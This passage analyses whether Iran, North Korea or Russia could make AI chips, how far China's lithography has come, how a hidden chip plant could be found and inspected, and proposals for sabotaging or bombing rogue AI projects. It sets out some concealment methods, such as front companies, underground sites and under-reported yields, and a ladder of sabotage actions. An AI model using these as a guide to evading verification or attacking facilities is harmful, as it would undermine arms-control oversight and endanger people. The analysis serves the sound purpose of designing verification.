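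Apart from this claim, there is little evidence of an Iranian chip industry. Iranian universities do research in microelectronics, but no Iranian plant is publicly known to make processors in volume. Investigators who took apart Iranian drones in Ukraine found mostly foreign chips. If SMIC did send tools and instructors, Iran might have had a small pilot line by early 2026, and the war may since have damaged it.

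### North Korea

Daily NK reports that North Korea's Academy of National Defense Science sent teams of about ten people to Dandong and several Russian cities to look for military components, including "miniature semiconductors". The report's single anonymous source said North Korea could not make the parts itself. The teams were to assess samples and find brokers and shipping routes.

This is thin evidence of what North Korea lacks. The report does not mention a chip plant, so the country could still have a small laboratory line or an old factory for simple parts. Advanced production is unlikely, however, because a government that could secretly make large AI chips would have little reason to send engineers abroad for small military ones.

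| | Research | Pilot production or first sales | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | EUV machines; a 130 nm lithography machine | A 350 nm lithography machine | Chips down to 90 nm, on foreign machines |
| Iran | University work | Possible, if the SMIC claim is true | None publicly known |
| North Korea | Unknown | Unknown | None publicly known |

### Chips for drones and missiles

Most weapons work well with old chips. The controller in a drone or missile reads a few sensors and adjusts the engine and control surfaces many times a second, which a processor from the 1990s could do. Some car and power electronics still use 350 nm technology, and Shilov notes that it could also serve military equipment.

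Weapons also need few wafers. A wafer 200 mm across, a common size in older plants, holds about 1,170 chips of 25 mm² each. If 80 percent of them work, one wafer supplies more than 900 drones with one controller each. A small plant could equip a large drone force using technology far less advanced than AI chips require.

Drones that recognise targets through a camera are an exception, because they need a small but fairly modern AI processor. Ukrainian investigators have found Nvidia's Jetson modules in Russian drones. These modules run a model already trained on larger computers, so Russia can import them in small numbers and doesn't need a frontier training cluster.

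A chip plant in Russia or Iran is therefore far more likely to make parts for weapons, cars or bank cards than chips for frontier AI. Governments may want it closed for military reasons, but its existence would be poor evidence of a forbidden AI project.

### Matching 10,000 H100s with old chips

A state with old chip factories could try to make up for worse chips by making more of them. Together, 10,000 H100s have a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^18 operations a second, or about 990 trillion each. Nvidia rates each chip at 700 watts, so all 10,000 draw 7 megawatts.

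Nvidia's GeForce GTX 280, a 65 nm graphics chip from 2008, has a rated peak of 0.933 trillion operations a second at 236 watts. The number needed to match the cluster is

9.9 × 10^18 / (9.33 × 10^11) ≈ 10.6 million

Together they would draw about 2.5 gigawatts, more than two large nuclear reactors produce. The Tesla K40, a 28 nm chip from 2013, reaches 4.29 trillion operations a second at 235 watts. Matching the cluster would take about 2.3 million K40s, drawing 0.54 gigawatts.

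These comparisons favor the H100 because its figure is for 16-bit numbers in circuits built specially for AI, while the older chips' figures are for 32-bit numbers in general-purpose circuits. On ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an H100 performs only about 67 trillion operations a second. Much of its advantage therefore comes from a better design, which engineers could partly reproduce at an old node.

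Google's first AI chip gives a rough idea of how much that would help. It went into use in 2015, also at 28 nm, and could do 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second on 75 watts. It worked at a quarter of that speed on 16-bit numbers, or 23 trillion operations a second. This is over five times the K40's speed for a third of the power, from a smaller piece of silicon. However, Google's chip used whole numbers and could only run finished models. Training needs more flexible arithmetic and much more traffic to memory. A reasonable guess is that a purpose-built training chip would need five to ten times fewer units than the graphics chips and about a tenth of the power:

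| Chip | Number that matches 10,000 H100s | Power of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 7 MW |
| 28 nm graphics chip | 2.3 million | 540 MW |
| 65 nm graphics chip | 10.6 million | 2,500 MW |
| Purpose-built 28 nm chip (estimate) | 230,000 to 460,000 | About 50 MW |
| Purpose-built 65 nm chip (estimate) | 1 to 2 million | About 250 MW |

These figures leave out servers and cooling, and a site that drew this much power would be hard to hide.

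Making this many chips would be slow, but perhaps feasible. About 36 chips as large as the GTX 280 fit on a 200 mm wafer. If half of them worked, a plant that finished 5,000 wafers a month would need almost ten years to make 10.6 million working chips. With the purpose-built design, it would need one to two years. Russia could not start until it had a working 65 nm plant, which it plans to have in 2028.

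The old chips would also do less useful work than their peak speed suggests. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes and fits in the memory of three H100s. The GTX 280 has one gigabyte of memory, so one copy of the model would need 200 chips, which would spend much of their time exchanging data. If each of 10.6 million chips broke down once in ten years on average, two would fail every minute. A new design could have more memory, but the state would have to make or import that memory too.

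Even a successful project would not bring a state to the frontier of AI. Ten thousand H100s are about 0.6 percent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Russia may have imported nearly 10,000 AI chips through India in five months. As long as states can smuggle chips on that scale, they have little reason to use a factory to make millions of outdated ones.

### How far China has come

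China is the best test of how far a state can get under export controls, because it has much more money, more engineers and a larger market than Iran, North Korea or Russia. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that China's chip plants will spend about $44 billion on equipment in 2026. That is nearly 400 times the $115 million that Iran has earmarked for AI.

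Iran, North Korea and Russia have no stock of DUV machines comparable to China's. China imported about 180 of them between 2021 and 2024, by the AI Futures Project's count. SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips by 2022, about four years after TSMC. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* notes that SMIC made them with DUV machines it had stockpiled from ASML before the restrictions took effect.

SMIC's most advanced process, N+3, is its third version of 7 nm. The STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner took apart a Kirin 9030 chip made on N+3 and found its circuits about as dense as those of TSMC's N6, a process from 2020 (*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, 2026). N+3's tightest wires are closer together than those in Intel's newest chips, but the team calls that comparison cherry-picked. SMIC reaches this density through heavy multipatterning, which makes production more complicated and harder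 to control.

The Kirin also uses much more energy than its rivals. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more integer work on 1 watt. Part of this gap comes from Huawei's design rather than SMIC's process. Some of the phones contained current-generation memory chips from Samsung, so even a flagship Chinese product relied partly on a foreign supplier.

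TechInsights, which analyses chips by taking them apart, says in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that SMIC's N+3 process works for phones but will not be viable for data-centre AI chips. It expects low yields because AI chips are much larger and the process is new. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* also reports that N+3 is significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. But TechInsights is judging commercial success, and a government that wants chips for security reasons can accept a yield that would ruin a private company. SMIC already makes Huawei's Ascend AI chips on earlier 7 nm processes.

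China is starting to make its own immersion DUV machines. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported in July 2026 that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun production. "Mass production" overstates the output, which is about five machines in 2026 and a planned 20 or so in 2027. ASML makes 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

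The machines are also well behind ASML's in quality. Analysts at the bank UBS compare China's abilities with ASML's in about 2004. Tom's Hardware likens the best Chinese machine, from a company called Yuliangsheng, to one ASML designed in 2008 for 32 nm chips. It expects that going below 10 nm would take a redesign and several more years.

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest large lithography company, says that more than 90 percent of the key components in its newest chipmaking machines are Chinese and that the machines are moving into volume production (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). This is the company's own account, and its record is weak. SMEE built a prototype 90 nm machine in 2011 and has sold hardly any since. Orders from SMIC would be much stronger evidence than an exhibition.

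Chinese companies do much better in etching and deposition. TrendForce reports that the memory maker YMTC bought about half its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted sales to it in 2022, and that it is now moving towards plants that use mostly Chinese tools. American controls have probably sped up this change.

China's EUV machine is still a prototype. A government project finished it in early 2025 using parts from older ASML systems, according to TrendForce (2025), summarising Reuters. It produces EUV light but, by the latest accounts, had not made a working chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

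Landau Flint, a Chinese start-up, showed a prototype EUV light source in Shanghai in autumn 2026. Its staff expect to need three to five years to prepare it for series production, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). The company's low-power model produces a little over 15 watts, but commercial EUV machines need hundreds.

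Forecasts put large-scale production much later. UBS thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade. The AI Futures Project bases its forecast on ASML's history, and judges that China's 2025 prototype resembles the demonstration machines ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC began 5 nm production with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later, so at the same pace China would reach that stage in 2037–2039. A similar calculation suggests that Chinese DUV machines capable of 7 nm production would be in wide commercial use in the mid-2030s.

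These dates conflict less than they seem to, because China could make a few working chips in 2030 and still not reach commercial production until 2038. But ASML is only one example, and China has some advantages that ASML lacked. It knows which approaches worked, it can take ASML's older machines apart, and its government is willing to pay for years of losses. AI may also speed up the engineering. However, Chinese suppliers have much less experience, and domestic firms make less than 1 percent of the photoresist that China's DUV lithography uses. Large-scale Chinese EUV production before the mid-2030s is possible but would be surprising.

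If China, with all its resources, needs that long, Iran, North Korea and Russia are unlikely to make advanced AI chips on their own before the 2040s. They could move much faster with Chinese help.

### Could China supply the others?

Chinese chipmakers have little spare capacity. SMIC, the country's only 7 nm-class contract manufacturer, used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising its prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Any AI chips it made for Russia would leave less capacity for Chinese customers.

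But a hostile state would need few chips by Chinese standards. If a tenth of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents are in China, 10,000 would be about half a percent of the Chinese stock. China could spare that many if it wanted to, so a shortage of chips is not a reliable barrier.

China's decision on whether to sell AI chips to these countries would mostly depend on its relations with the United States. President Trump said in July 2026 that Xi Jinping had told him that neither China nor Chinese companies would give or sell weapons to Iran, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Even if Xi keeps his word, he may not count AI chips as weapons. China has also shown that it will defy US sanctions when its interests are at stake. In May it forbade people and companies in China to comply with US sanctions on five Chinese firms that dealt in Iranian oil.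 A sale to North Korea would also breach UN sanctions.

China would give up more by helping another state build an advanced plant than by selling it chips. China makes only a handful of immersion lithography machines a year and wants all of them at home. It could more easily spare older lithography machines, etching and deposition tools, and instructors. These would help Iran or Russia make better chips for weapons, and experienced instructors could raise the yield of a plant that already had machines.

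Buying finished Chinese chips for frontier AI would be much quicker than building a plant. Beijing would probably prefer that too, because a state that buys chips has to come back for the next generation, but would eventually stop needing China if it had its own advanced plant.

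## How a hidden chip plant could be found

Iran or Russia could try to build a chip plant in secret, perhaps with Chinese machines and instructors. Other governments would have to find it with national technical means, ways of watching another state without its consent, such as satellites and intercepted messages. The plant would need a steady supply of unusual goods and skilled people, and most of these leave traces.

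### What a fab cannot do without

| What the fab needs | Where it leaves a trace | How a state could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography, etching and deposition machines | Makers' sales and service records, customs data | Front companies, second-hand or domestic machines |
| Silicon wafers, special gases and photoresist | Suppliers' records, gas tanks in satellite images | Stockpiles, orders through a legal electronics firm |
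| Ultrapure water | Treatment plants and waste ponds in satellite images | A site among other heavy water users |
| Steady power | Grid data, substations, heat in infrared images | Its own generators, a site inside a power station |
| Clean rooms | Specialist contractors, large air-handling units | An underground hall, an existing factory |
| Trained staff | Defectors, intercepted messages | A small staff under guard |
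| Money | Banks' reports of unusual payments | Shell companies, cash, barter |

Chipmaking machines are the best clue, because a production line needs dozens of kinds, and the few companies that make them keep records of their buyers. Customs officers can also look for imports that exceed what a country's known plants could use. But these records help much less when the seller's government supports the buyer. If SMIC did send chipmaking tools to Iran, the best records are in China, where American investigators cannot demand them.

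Escaping gases might reveal a fab from a distance. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that inspectors can detect particles from uranium enrichment centrifuges some way off, and sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Fabs come closer to having one than data centres do, because they clean their machines with nitrogen trifluoride, a gas that comes almost entirely from industry, and some of it escapes. In a partial precedent, scientists in 2019 used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 to eastern China. But those emissions amounted to thousands of tonnes a year, and a small fab with good filters would release far less. Factories that make screens and solar panels also use nitrogen trifluoride.

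People can reveal what the building is for, which few other sources can. Suppose a plant has 300 employees and each has a one in 200 chance per year of telling a foreign government about it. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78 percent. If each employee's chance is only one in 10,000, as it might be in North Korea, the chance that at least one does so falls to about 3 percent.

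Financial intelligence is also weaker against hostile states. Wasil and colleagues cite a case in which a bank's report of suspicious activity exposed an international bribery scheme and led authorities to seize more than $100 million. But sanctions have already pushed much of Iran's and North Korea's trade out of the banks that file such reports.

### Small plants and hidden product lines

A large modern fab is hard to miss, since it can draw 100 megawatts or more and covers an area of several football fields. A small one is much less conspicuous. TSMC's published totals for 2023 work out at roughly 2,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 8 cubic metres of water for each 300 mm wafer. For the small plant imagined earlier, which finishes 1,000 wafers a month, that means

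2,000 kWh × 1,000 / 720 hours ≈ 2.8 megawatts

and about 270 cubic metres of water a day. A small plant would be less efficient than TSMC, partly because its clean-room fans have to run whatever the output. But even at three times these figures, it would need only about 8 megawatts, and many ordinary factories use more.

If the state put such a plant inside a chemical works or an electronics factory, outsiders could learn almost nothing from its power use, water use or heat. They would mostly have to rely on tracking purchases of machines and special materials, and on people who had worked there. Putting the plant underground would hide the building too. Scher and Thiergart warn that methods for finding underground data centres may not distinguish them from other underground construction, and the same problem would arise with a chip plant.

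A state could also hide a product line in a known plant. Russia, for example, could officially make parts for bank cards in Zelenograd and secretly make AI chips in the same plant. Satellites would be nearly useless, because the building, the power and the staff would all have an innocent explanation. But the plant's machines limit what the hidden line can make. A plant equipped for 90 nm chips cannot switch to 7 nm chips without new lithography machines and different photoresist, so investigators should watch for changes in what a known plant buys.

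### Finding the fab or finding its chips

Koopmanschap and Barten expect a covert fab to remain larger and easier to detect than the data centres that would use its chips. They base this on judgement rather than calculation, and it depends on how many chips the state needs.

The small plant in the example makes about 216,000 working chips a year. If each chip needed about 1 kilowatt including cooling, as an H100 does, a year's output would draw about 216 megawatts, more than 20 times as much as the plant itself. Chips made with older technology would need even more power for the same work. For a programme of this size, the data centre is therefore much easier to detect than the plant.

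For a small programme, the comparison reverses, and the fab draws more power than the cluster. A cluster of 1,000 chips draws about 1 megawatt and looks like an ordinary commercial building, but the fab still needs at least one of each type of machine. If a fab cannot run on less than about 8 megawatts, a cluster would need about 8,000 chips to use as much power. Even then, the fab would leave more traces of other kinds, because it keeps buying materials for as long as it runs.

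Cooling equipment usually reveals a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a 10-megawatt data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so towers beside a small building are suspicious. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. Koopmanschap and Barten set the limit for reliable satellite detection at 10 megawatts because a computer program tested by Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above that size and missed every one below it. This was a single small test, and intelligence agencies may do better.

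A determined state could hide the cooling as well. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could carry out a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but only in demanding conditions. Infrared sensors would probably find such a site only in very shallow or calm water. Underwater microphones and small robotic submarines might work better, and maintenance visits could be easy to spot. A data centre in a mine would be easier to maintain, and perhaps easier to find once built, but the builders could pass off its construction as mining.

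### Why several studies would track chips from the source

Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips from the factory than search for hidden data centres, which are hard to find. They argue that a state could train one model across twenty hidden clusters, each containing 5,000 H100s and drawing about 6 megawatts. Even if this cost 30 percent more than using one site, a government could afford it. Most data centres also contain no AI chips, so inspecting them all would waste effort and intrude on secret government networks. By contrast, fewer than 20 fabs make the parts that AI chips need.

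*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using records from the suppliers of other data-centre equipment, since a data centre has many specialised components besides chips. According to the study, these methods would struggle to detect sites that were under water or kept very secret.

Tracking chips from the source works better for new chips than for those already sold. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China, working together, could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips through customer records and visible data centres, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. If the untraced chips were typical, 1.5 percent of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents would be about 300,000, enough for a very large secret project. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the same team says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that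 substantial uncertainty remains.

Chip records would not reveal a secret fab, because its chips would never enter them. To find one, governments would also have to track chipmaking machines, as Koopmanschap and Barten recommend. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also proposes restricting materials such as silicon wafers and monitoring industrial construction for new fabs. Tracking would be weakest for machines sold before it began. A few of the lithography machines China has already imported could equip a small plant elsewhere.

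### What inspectors could establish

Inspectors can learn much more inside a fab than from satellite images. Wasil and colleagues point out that inspectors can tell from the machines what kind of chips a plant can make. A plant with an EUV machine, for instance, could make very advanced ones. Inspectors could also take half-finished chips from the line to check whether they contained any reporting or licensing functions that an agreement required.

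Wasil and colleagues add that the floor area or the number of lithography machines puts a ceiling on output. If a plant has *m* machines, each machine exposes *e* wafers an hour, and a finished wafer needs *k* exposures, then in *h* hours

finished wafers ≤ *m* × *e* × *h* / *k*

A plant with one machine that exposes 200 wafers an hour can finish at most 200 × 720 / 60 = 2,400 wafers in a 720-hour month if the chip needs 60 exposures. With 60 large chips on each wafer, that is 144,000 chips if all of them work and about 43,000 at a yield of 30 percent. Real output would be lower because machines stop for maintenance. This limit applies only to the machines that inspectors have seen, so inspectors also have to confirm that the plant has no hidden rooms.

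Counting wafers gives a closer estimate, but a plant could still cheat by under-reporting its yield. Suppose it starts 1,000 wafers a month and reports a yield of 30 percent, or 18,000 working chips. If the true yield is 40 percent, it could hide another 6,000 chips each month. Without their packaging, 6,000 chips the size of an H100 would take up only about four litres. Inspectors would therefore have to count the failed chips too and watch workers destroy them. Under the draft treaty from MIRI, the American group that wants a halt to AI development, broken AI chips similarly count as working until someone certifies their destruction.

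Counting still does not show that a chip contains only what its designers say it does. No single technique reliably reveals tampering, so *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining several, applying the strictest checks to the most important chips, and having neutral outside bodies do the checking.

Chipmakers guard their processes closely. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that each additional check may expose strategically valuable information, while limits on what inspectors see leave doubts that opponents of an agreement can exploit. This is a strong objection to giving inspectors free access to a leading fab, but a weaker one to counting machines and wafers, which reveals little about how a company gets its yield.

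### The draft treaty and the problem of cheating

Article VI of MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have a technical body monitor every stage of chip production, from the manufacture of processors and high-bandwidth memory to testing, packaging and assembly. The body would then track each new AI chip until it was installed in a declared data centre. Any plant it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's executive council could also cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year, to prevent countries from stockpiling them and then withdrawing from the treaty.

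The article's rules are stricter for chipmaking machines than for AI chips. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but they would need the whole council's consent to sell chipmaking machines. This is meant to keep a country from building up a chip industry as a member and then leaving the treaty. Sales of either to non-members would normally be forbidden.

The draft cites as a precedent the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. It allowed 13 years of inspections at former missile plants, where inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Checking vehicles would not work for chips, because a worker could carry hundreds of them out in a bag, so the monitoring would have to take place inside the plant.

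If Iran, North Korea and Russia never signed, Article VI would affect them mainly through its ban on sales. The draft assumes that the United States and China lead the coalition. If China joined and complied, these states would lose their most likely source of chipmaking machines. If China stayed out, the article would do little to stop Iran from equipping a fab with Chinese machines.

MIRI's researchers also answer the objection that states would sign an agreement and then cheat. They expect monitoring to find the vast majority of existing chips and effectively all new ones, and they think governments that feared extinction would accept very intrusive inspections. One of the researchers guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, and expects that number to shrink as chips wear out.

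Even at the low end of that guess, 10,000 H100s running at the speed assumed earlier would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 operations per training run in about three days. The draft sets the limit low to leave a safety margin, so one breach would not necessarily produce a dangerous system. But MIRI's answer depends heavily on also stopping research that would let a cheat do more with few chips, and its researchers admit that their plans for verifying limits on research are still in development.

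In an Oxford report, Harack and colleagues test their conclusions against four pessimistic assumptions: developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover that work. They still find that many AI agreements appear verifiable without speculative new technology, although some would need large investments in equipment. They are much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons.

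These findings give little reassurance that a hidden fab would be found. They rest on pessimistic assumptions about technology and secrecy, but the main methods still depend on the inspected state's cooperation.

### How long secret nuclear sites stayed secret

Past efforts to find secret nuclear plants are the best available evidence on whether governments can find a hidden fab. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems in wide use have had no known major failure. Inspectors under an earlier, weaker system concentrated on sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, but the weapons programmes behind those undeclared sites were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon.

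| Site | Building began | Exposure | Time | Source of the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About 2000 | August 2002 | About 2 years | An Iranian exile group made it public; Western intelligence probably knew already |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2006 or 2007 | September 2009 | 2 to 3 years | American, British and French intelligence |
| Yongbyon enrichment plant, North Korea | April 2009, by its own account | November 2010 | About 1.5 years | North Korea showed it to visiting American scientists |
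| Kangson, a suspected enrichment plant, North Korea | About 2002 | 2018 | About 16 years | American intelligence, years earlier; outside researchers made it public |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | About 2001 | 2007 to Israel, 2008 to the public | About 6 years | Photographs that Israel reportedly copied from a Syrian official's computer |

Iran and Syria have disputed parts of this history. Iran said it had not yet been required to declare Natanz or Fordow because neither contained nuclear material. Syria said Al Kibar was an ordinary military building.

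Human sources and secret intelligence played a larger part in these discoveries than satellites did. American satellites had photographed the building at Al Kibar before 2007, but analysts could not tell what it was until they saw pictures of the inside. The plant at Yongbyon stood in a complex that satellites had photographed for decades, but outsiders didn't know about the centrifuges until North Korea displayed them. International inspectors made none of the five discoveries, and Baker notes that they rely on national intelligence agencies for tips about undeclared sites.

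The table is biased towards successful detection, because it can include only sites that someone eventually found. Kangson shows how long a site can stay out of public view in a very closed country.

Intelligence agencies can also report a weapons programme that doesn't exist. Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, American intelligence judged that the country was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because it had bought aluminium tubes that could be used in centrifuges. The tubes were for rockets, and American-led investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. UN inspectors in Iraq had reported before the war that they found no evidence of a revived programme, so access on the ground gave a better answer than intelligence from outside. But inspectors can miss a programme too, and Baker points out that Iraq came close to a bomb before 1991 despite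 inspections.

A chip plant would in some ways be easier to find than an enrichment plant, because its machines come from fewer suppliers and it needs fresh materials every week. Its operators would also need years of practice to make a high share of working chips, so a discovery after six years, as with Syria's secret reactor, might still come before the plant had made many useful chips.

But a mistake like the one over Iraq's tubes would be easier to make about a fab. Chip plants are legal and common, while a secret enrichment plant breaks a widely accepted rule and has few uses besides making weapons. A government that bought etching machines through a front company would look guilty whether it wanted to make AI chips or drone controllers. Outsiders would need evidence of what the plant made, as well as evidence that it existed, before they could justify a serious response.

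### When several methods miss the same plant

Wasil and colleagues hope that several imperfect methods can cover one another's weaknesses. This works only to the extent that the methods fail for different reasons. If three methods each have a 50 percent chance of finding a plant and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.5)^3 = 87.5 percent

If all three miss the same plants, the chance stays at 50 percent, however many such methods a government adds.

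Most real cases would fall in between. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the state builds deep underground with its own power supply, which defeats satellite images, heat sensors and grid data together. If each method finds a plant built any other way 71 percent of the time, its overall chance of success is still 50 percent, and the three together succeed about 68 percent of the time. Adding methods that an underground plant also defeats could never raise the combined chance above 70 percent, but a defector might reveal the plant.

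Agreement between sources can also give false confidence, because a claim repeated by several agencies is still one piece of evidence if they all got it from the same place. Before the Iraq war, several governments' intelligence services shared reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Niger, and documents behind those reports turned out to be forgeries.

The best way to find a hidden fab would be to combine supplier records, satellite images and reports from people with inside knowledge, because a state would have to evade each one differently. If China helped the state by supplying machines and materials and handling payments through its banks, other governments would lose the customs, supplier and financial records. They would have to rely on satellites, intercepted messages and human sources, and satellites would help little in finding a small plant on a shared site.

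## Proposals to stop AI projects by force

Some writers on AI risk argue that states should be ready to sabotage or bomb a hidden data centre or chip plant discovered in a country that rejects all limits on AI, if sanctions fail to stop the project. Their proposals differ mainly in what evidence would justify an attack and who would decide.

### Yudkowsky's essay and MIRI's draft treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, expects artificial superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) to kill everyone if developers build it with anything like today's methods. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which Time magazine published in March 2023, he called on governments to shut down every large GPU cluster and cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI. They would lower the cap as algorithms improved and exempt nobody, not even their own armed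 forces.

Yudkowsky also wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a GPU cluster, other governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, which he has since denied. He meant that states should be ready to destroy the data centre even if its owner had nuclear weapons and made nuclear threats.

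MIRI's draft treaty gives a member suspected of a breach five days to answer an inquiry, according to MIRI's summary. If the Executive Council (initially only the United States and China) confirms the breach, it can require more monitoring, make the member give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes.

A state that never signed cannot rely on such a procedure. Under *Article I*, only members may own AI chips or chip plants that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* obliges each member to assist, or at least not impede, other members' reasonable measures against projects in non-member states, but it does not require any member to attack.

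Article XII of the draft treaty sets the rules on force, in the version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A member state may act if it has credible evidence that a state is trying to develop superintelligence or is about to start. Except in emergencies, the member must first try milder measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may then sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy the facilities that directly enable it. The member must publish its targets and when it will stop, and it may not annex territory or seek regime change. Other members promise not to retaliate.

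These are real limits, but each member judges its own evidence. The Executive Council reviews attacks, but members don't need its approval first. Because the Council decides unanimously, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. The exception for emergencies may also be broad, since the article justifies early attacks on the grounds that AI threats move quickly.

The treaty's low thresholds can also make force hard to justify. Members must place any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations. Bombing a hidden cluster of that size would hardly meet the article's requirement that attacks be necessary and proportionate.

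David Abecassis, who works on the agreement at MIRI, describes it as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. Iran or Russia would more likely see it as an alliance of their adversaries claiming a right to bomb them.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from rivalry between great powers instead of a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the AI data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with the only superintelligence could dominate all others, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. They expect that rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival and would sabotage the project before it succeeded. A state that expects sabotage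 has less reason to attempt such a project.

They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed. The argument needs four premises:

1. Rivals can see a dangerous project before it succeeds.
2. They can disable it.
3. They would rather sabotage it than wait.
4. They can do so without starting an uncontrolled war.

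Hendrycks and colleagues think espionage and sabotage are fairly easy. They argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground would take three to five times as long.

A simple model shows how the premises interact. Let *p* be the probability that the project leads to disaster if nobody stops it, and *L* the cost of that disaster. Let *s* be the probability that an attack prevents it, *w* the probability that the attack starts a war, and *W* the cost of the war. Attacking is better than waiting when

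*s* × *p* × *L* > *w* × *W*

Suppose *s* is 0.5 and *w* is 0.1. If *p* is 0.5, an attack makes sense when the disaster would be more than 0.4 times as bad as the war. If *p* is 0.05, the disaster has to be more than four times as bad. Someone who thinks the disaster would be human extinction can therefore justify an attack on slight evidence, which helps explain why Yudkowsky would accept a risk of war that most governments would not.

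Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a trained model, secretly degrading training, making GPUs fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Attacking data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants |
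| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening assets unrelated to AI |

They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so a developer may mistake a covert attack for a bug, which may let the attacker avoid a diplomatic crisis.

They also propose measures to stop sabotage from turning into war. Governments would explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance, so that none mistook a cyberattack for the start of an invasion. They would prepare more cyberattacks to avoid resorting to bombing, and build large data centres far from cities. Inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site follows the rules, would distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. States would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in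 1972 to keep each side vulnerable.

### Seeing a dangerous project in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) doubts that rivals could observe each other's AI projects well enough for deterrence to work. He notes that governments can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less to develop than its American rivals. Progress could also come too fast for spies to report, or be spread across many laboratories. Spying could itself cause a crisis, particularly if spies also stole secrets.

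A false alarm or a missed threat could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence and attacks. In another, the United States overlooks a new kind of model and does nothing.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that any race to superintelligence has this problem and that MAIM's inspections would reduce it. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that rivals can detect a project in time to stop it. The inspections also require the developer's cooperation, which a hostile state is unlikely to give.

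Even with good intelligence, a government still has to know what should trigger an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast an unmistakable nuclear launch with AI development, which advances by small steps. A state could approach superintelligence without ever taking a step that clearly justified an attack.

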